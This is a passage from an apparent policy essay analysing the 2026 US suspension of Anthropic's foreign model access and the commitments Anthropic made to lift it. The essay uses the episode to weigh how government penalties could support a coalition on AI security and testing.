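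The department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department can restore the controls if Anthropic doesn't keep these commitments. Anthropic's own list of commitments also includes early access for government testers, staff to work alongside them and a significant amount of computing capacity for government research.

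These are much closer to commitments on AI risk than anything the government obtained in return for a site, a pipeline or an air permit. They also apply to future models, wherever Anthropic trains them. Building a private gas plant, renting chips from a different cloud company or moving to another state would not have helped Anthropic, because the restriction was on who could use the model.

Such a suspension can cost a developer billions of dollars. At an estimated $100 billion a year, a gigawatt of computing earns about $4.9 billion in 18 days, roughly the price of the power plant that supplies it. Anthropic lost less than that per gigawatt because its other models stayed available and could use the same chips. But a developer that had spent $5 billion to avoid depending on the government for electricity could lose a similar sum in under three weeks because it still depended on the government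 for access to foreign customers.

In Nordhaus's terms, this is an external penalty, because it comes from outside the arrangement it supports. It could supply the penalty on outsiders that a club based on power lacks. But the June letter was a poor version of such a penalty, because Anthropic was already cooperating. It had a partnership with the Commerce Department for testing models before release, and says it had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. If a cooperative developer can lose its foreign customers overnight, cooperation offers little protection, and other developers have less reason to join.

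Anthropic was also already doing part of what it promised, so the letter shows that a developer will accept modest commitments to get its customers back. A company that strongly objected to government testing might have gone to court instead.

It would have had grounds to contest the letter. IAPS notes that the letter relied on rules about foreign military and intelligence users, and that it was unclear whether those rules cover someone who uses a model over the internet without receiving its weights.

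The threat may also have affected other developers. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't optimal. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to be careful, but refusing would have been harder just after a competitor had lost its customers for refusing a request.

A coalition would need to account for the limits of this leverage. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use by American staff has no foreign access to lose, and Chinese developers can ignore the rule unless they need something else from the United States. Foreign customers may also look for suppliers that Washington can't switch off. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the episode proof of a "kill switch" and used it to argue for AI independent of the United States. More customers are likely to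 agree with them each time Washington uses the power.

A more useful version would set the rules before a dispute. Developers that accepted published commitments on security and testing could receive a general license to serve customers in most countries, while those that refused would have to apply for a license for each model. Refusing would carry a predictable penalty, even for a developer with its own power plant. Members would gain some of the customers that a holdout lost, which would give them a reason to support the penalty, as member countries do with the tariff in Nordhaus's model. The government would still have to keep a promise not to suspend a member's license over an unrelated dispute. That promise would have been hard to believe in June 2026, when Anthropic was already on a Pentagon blacklist.
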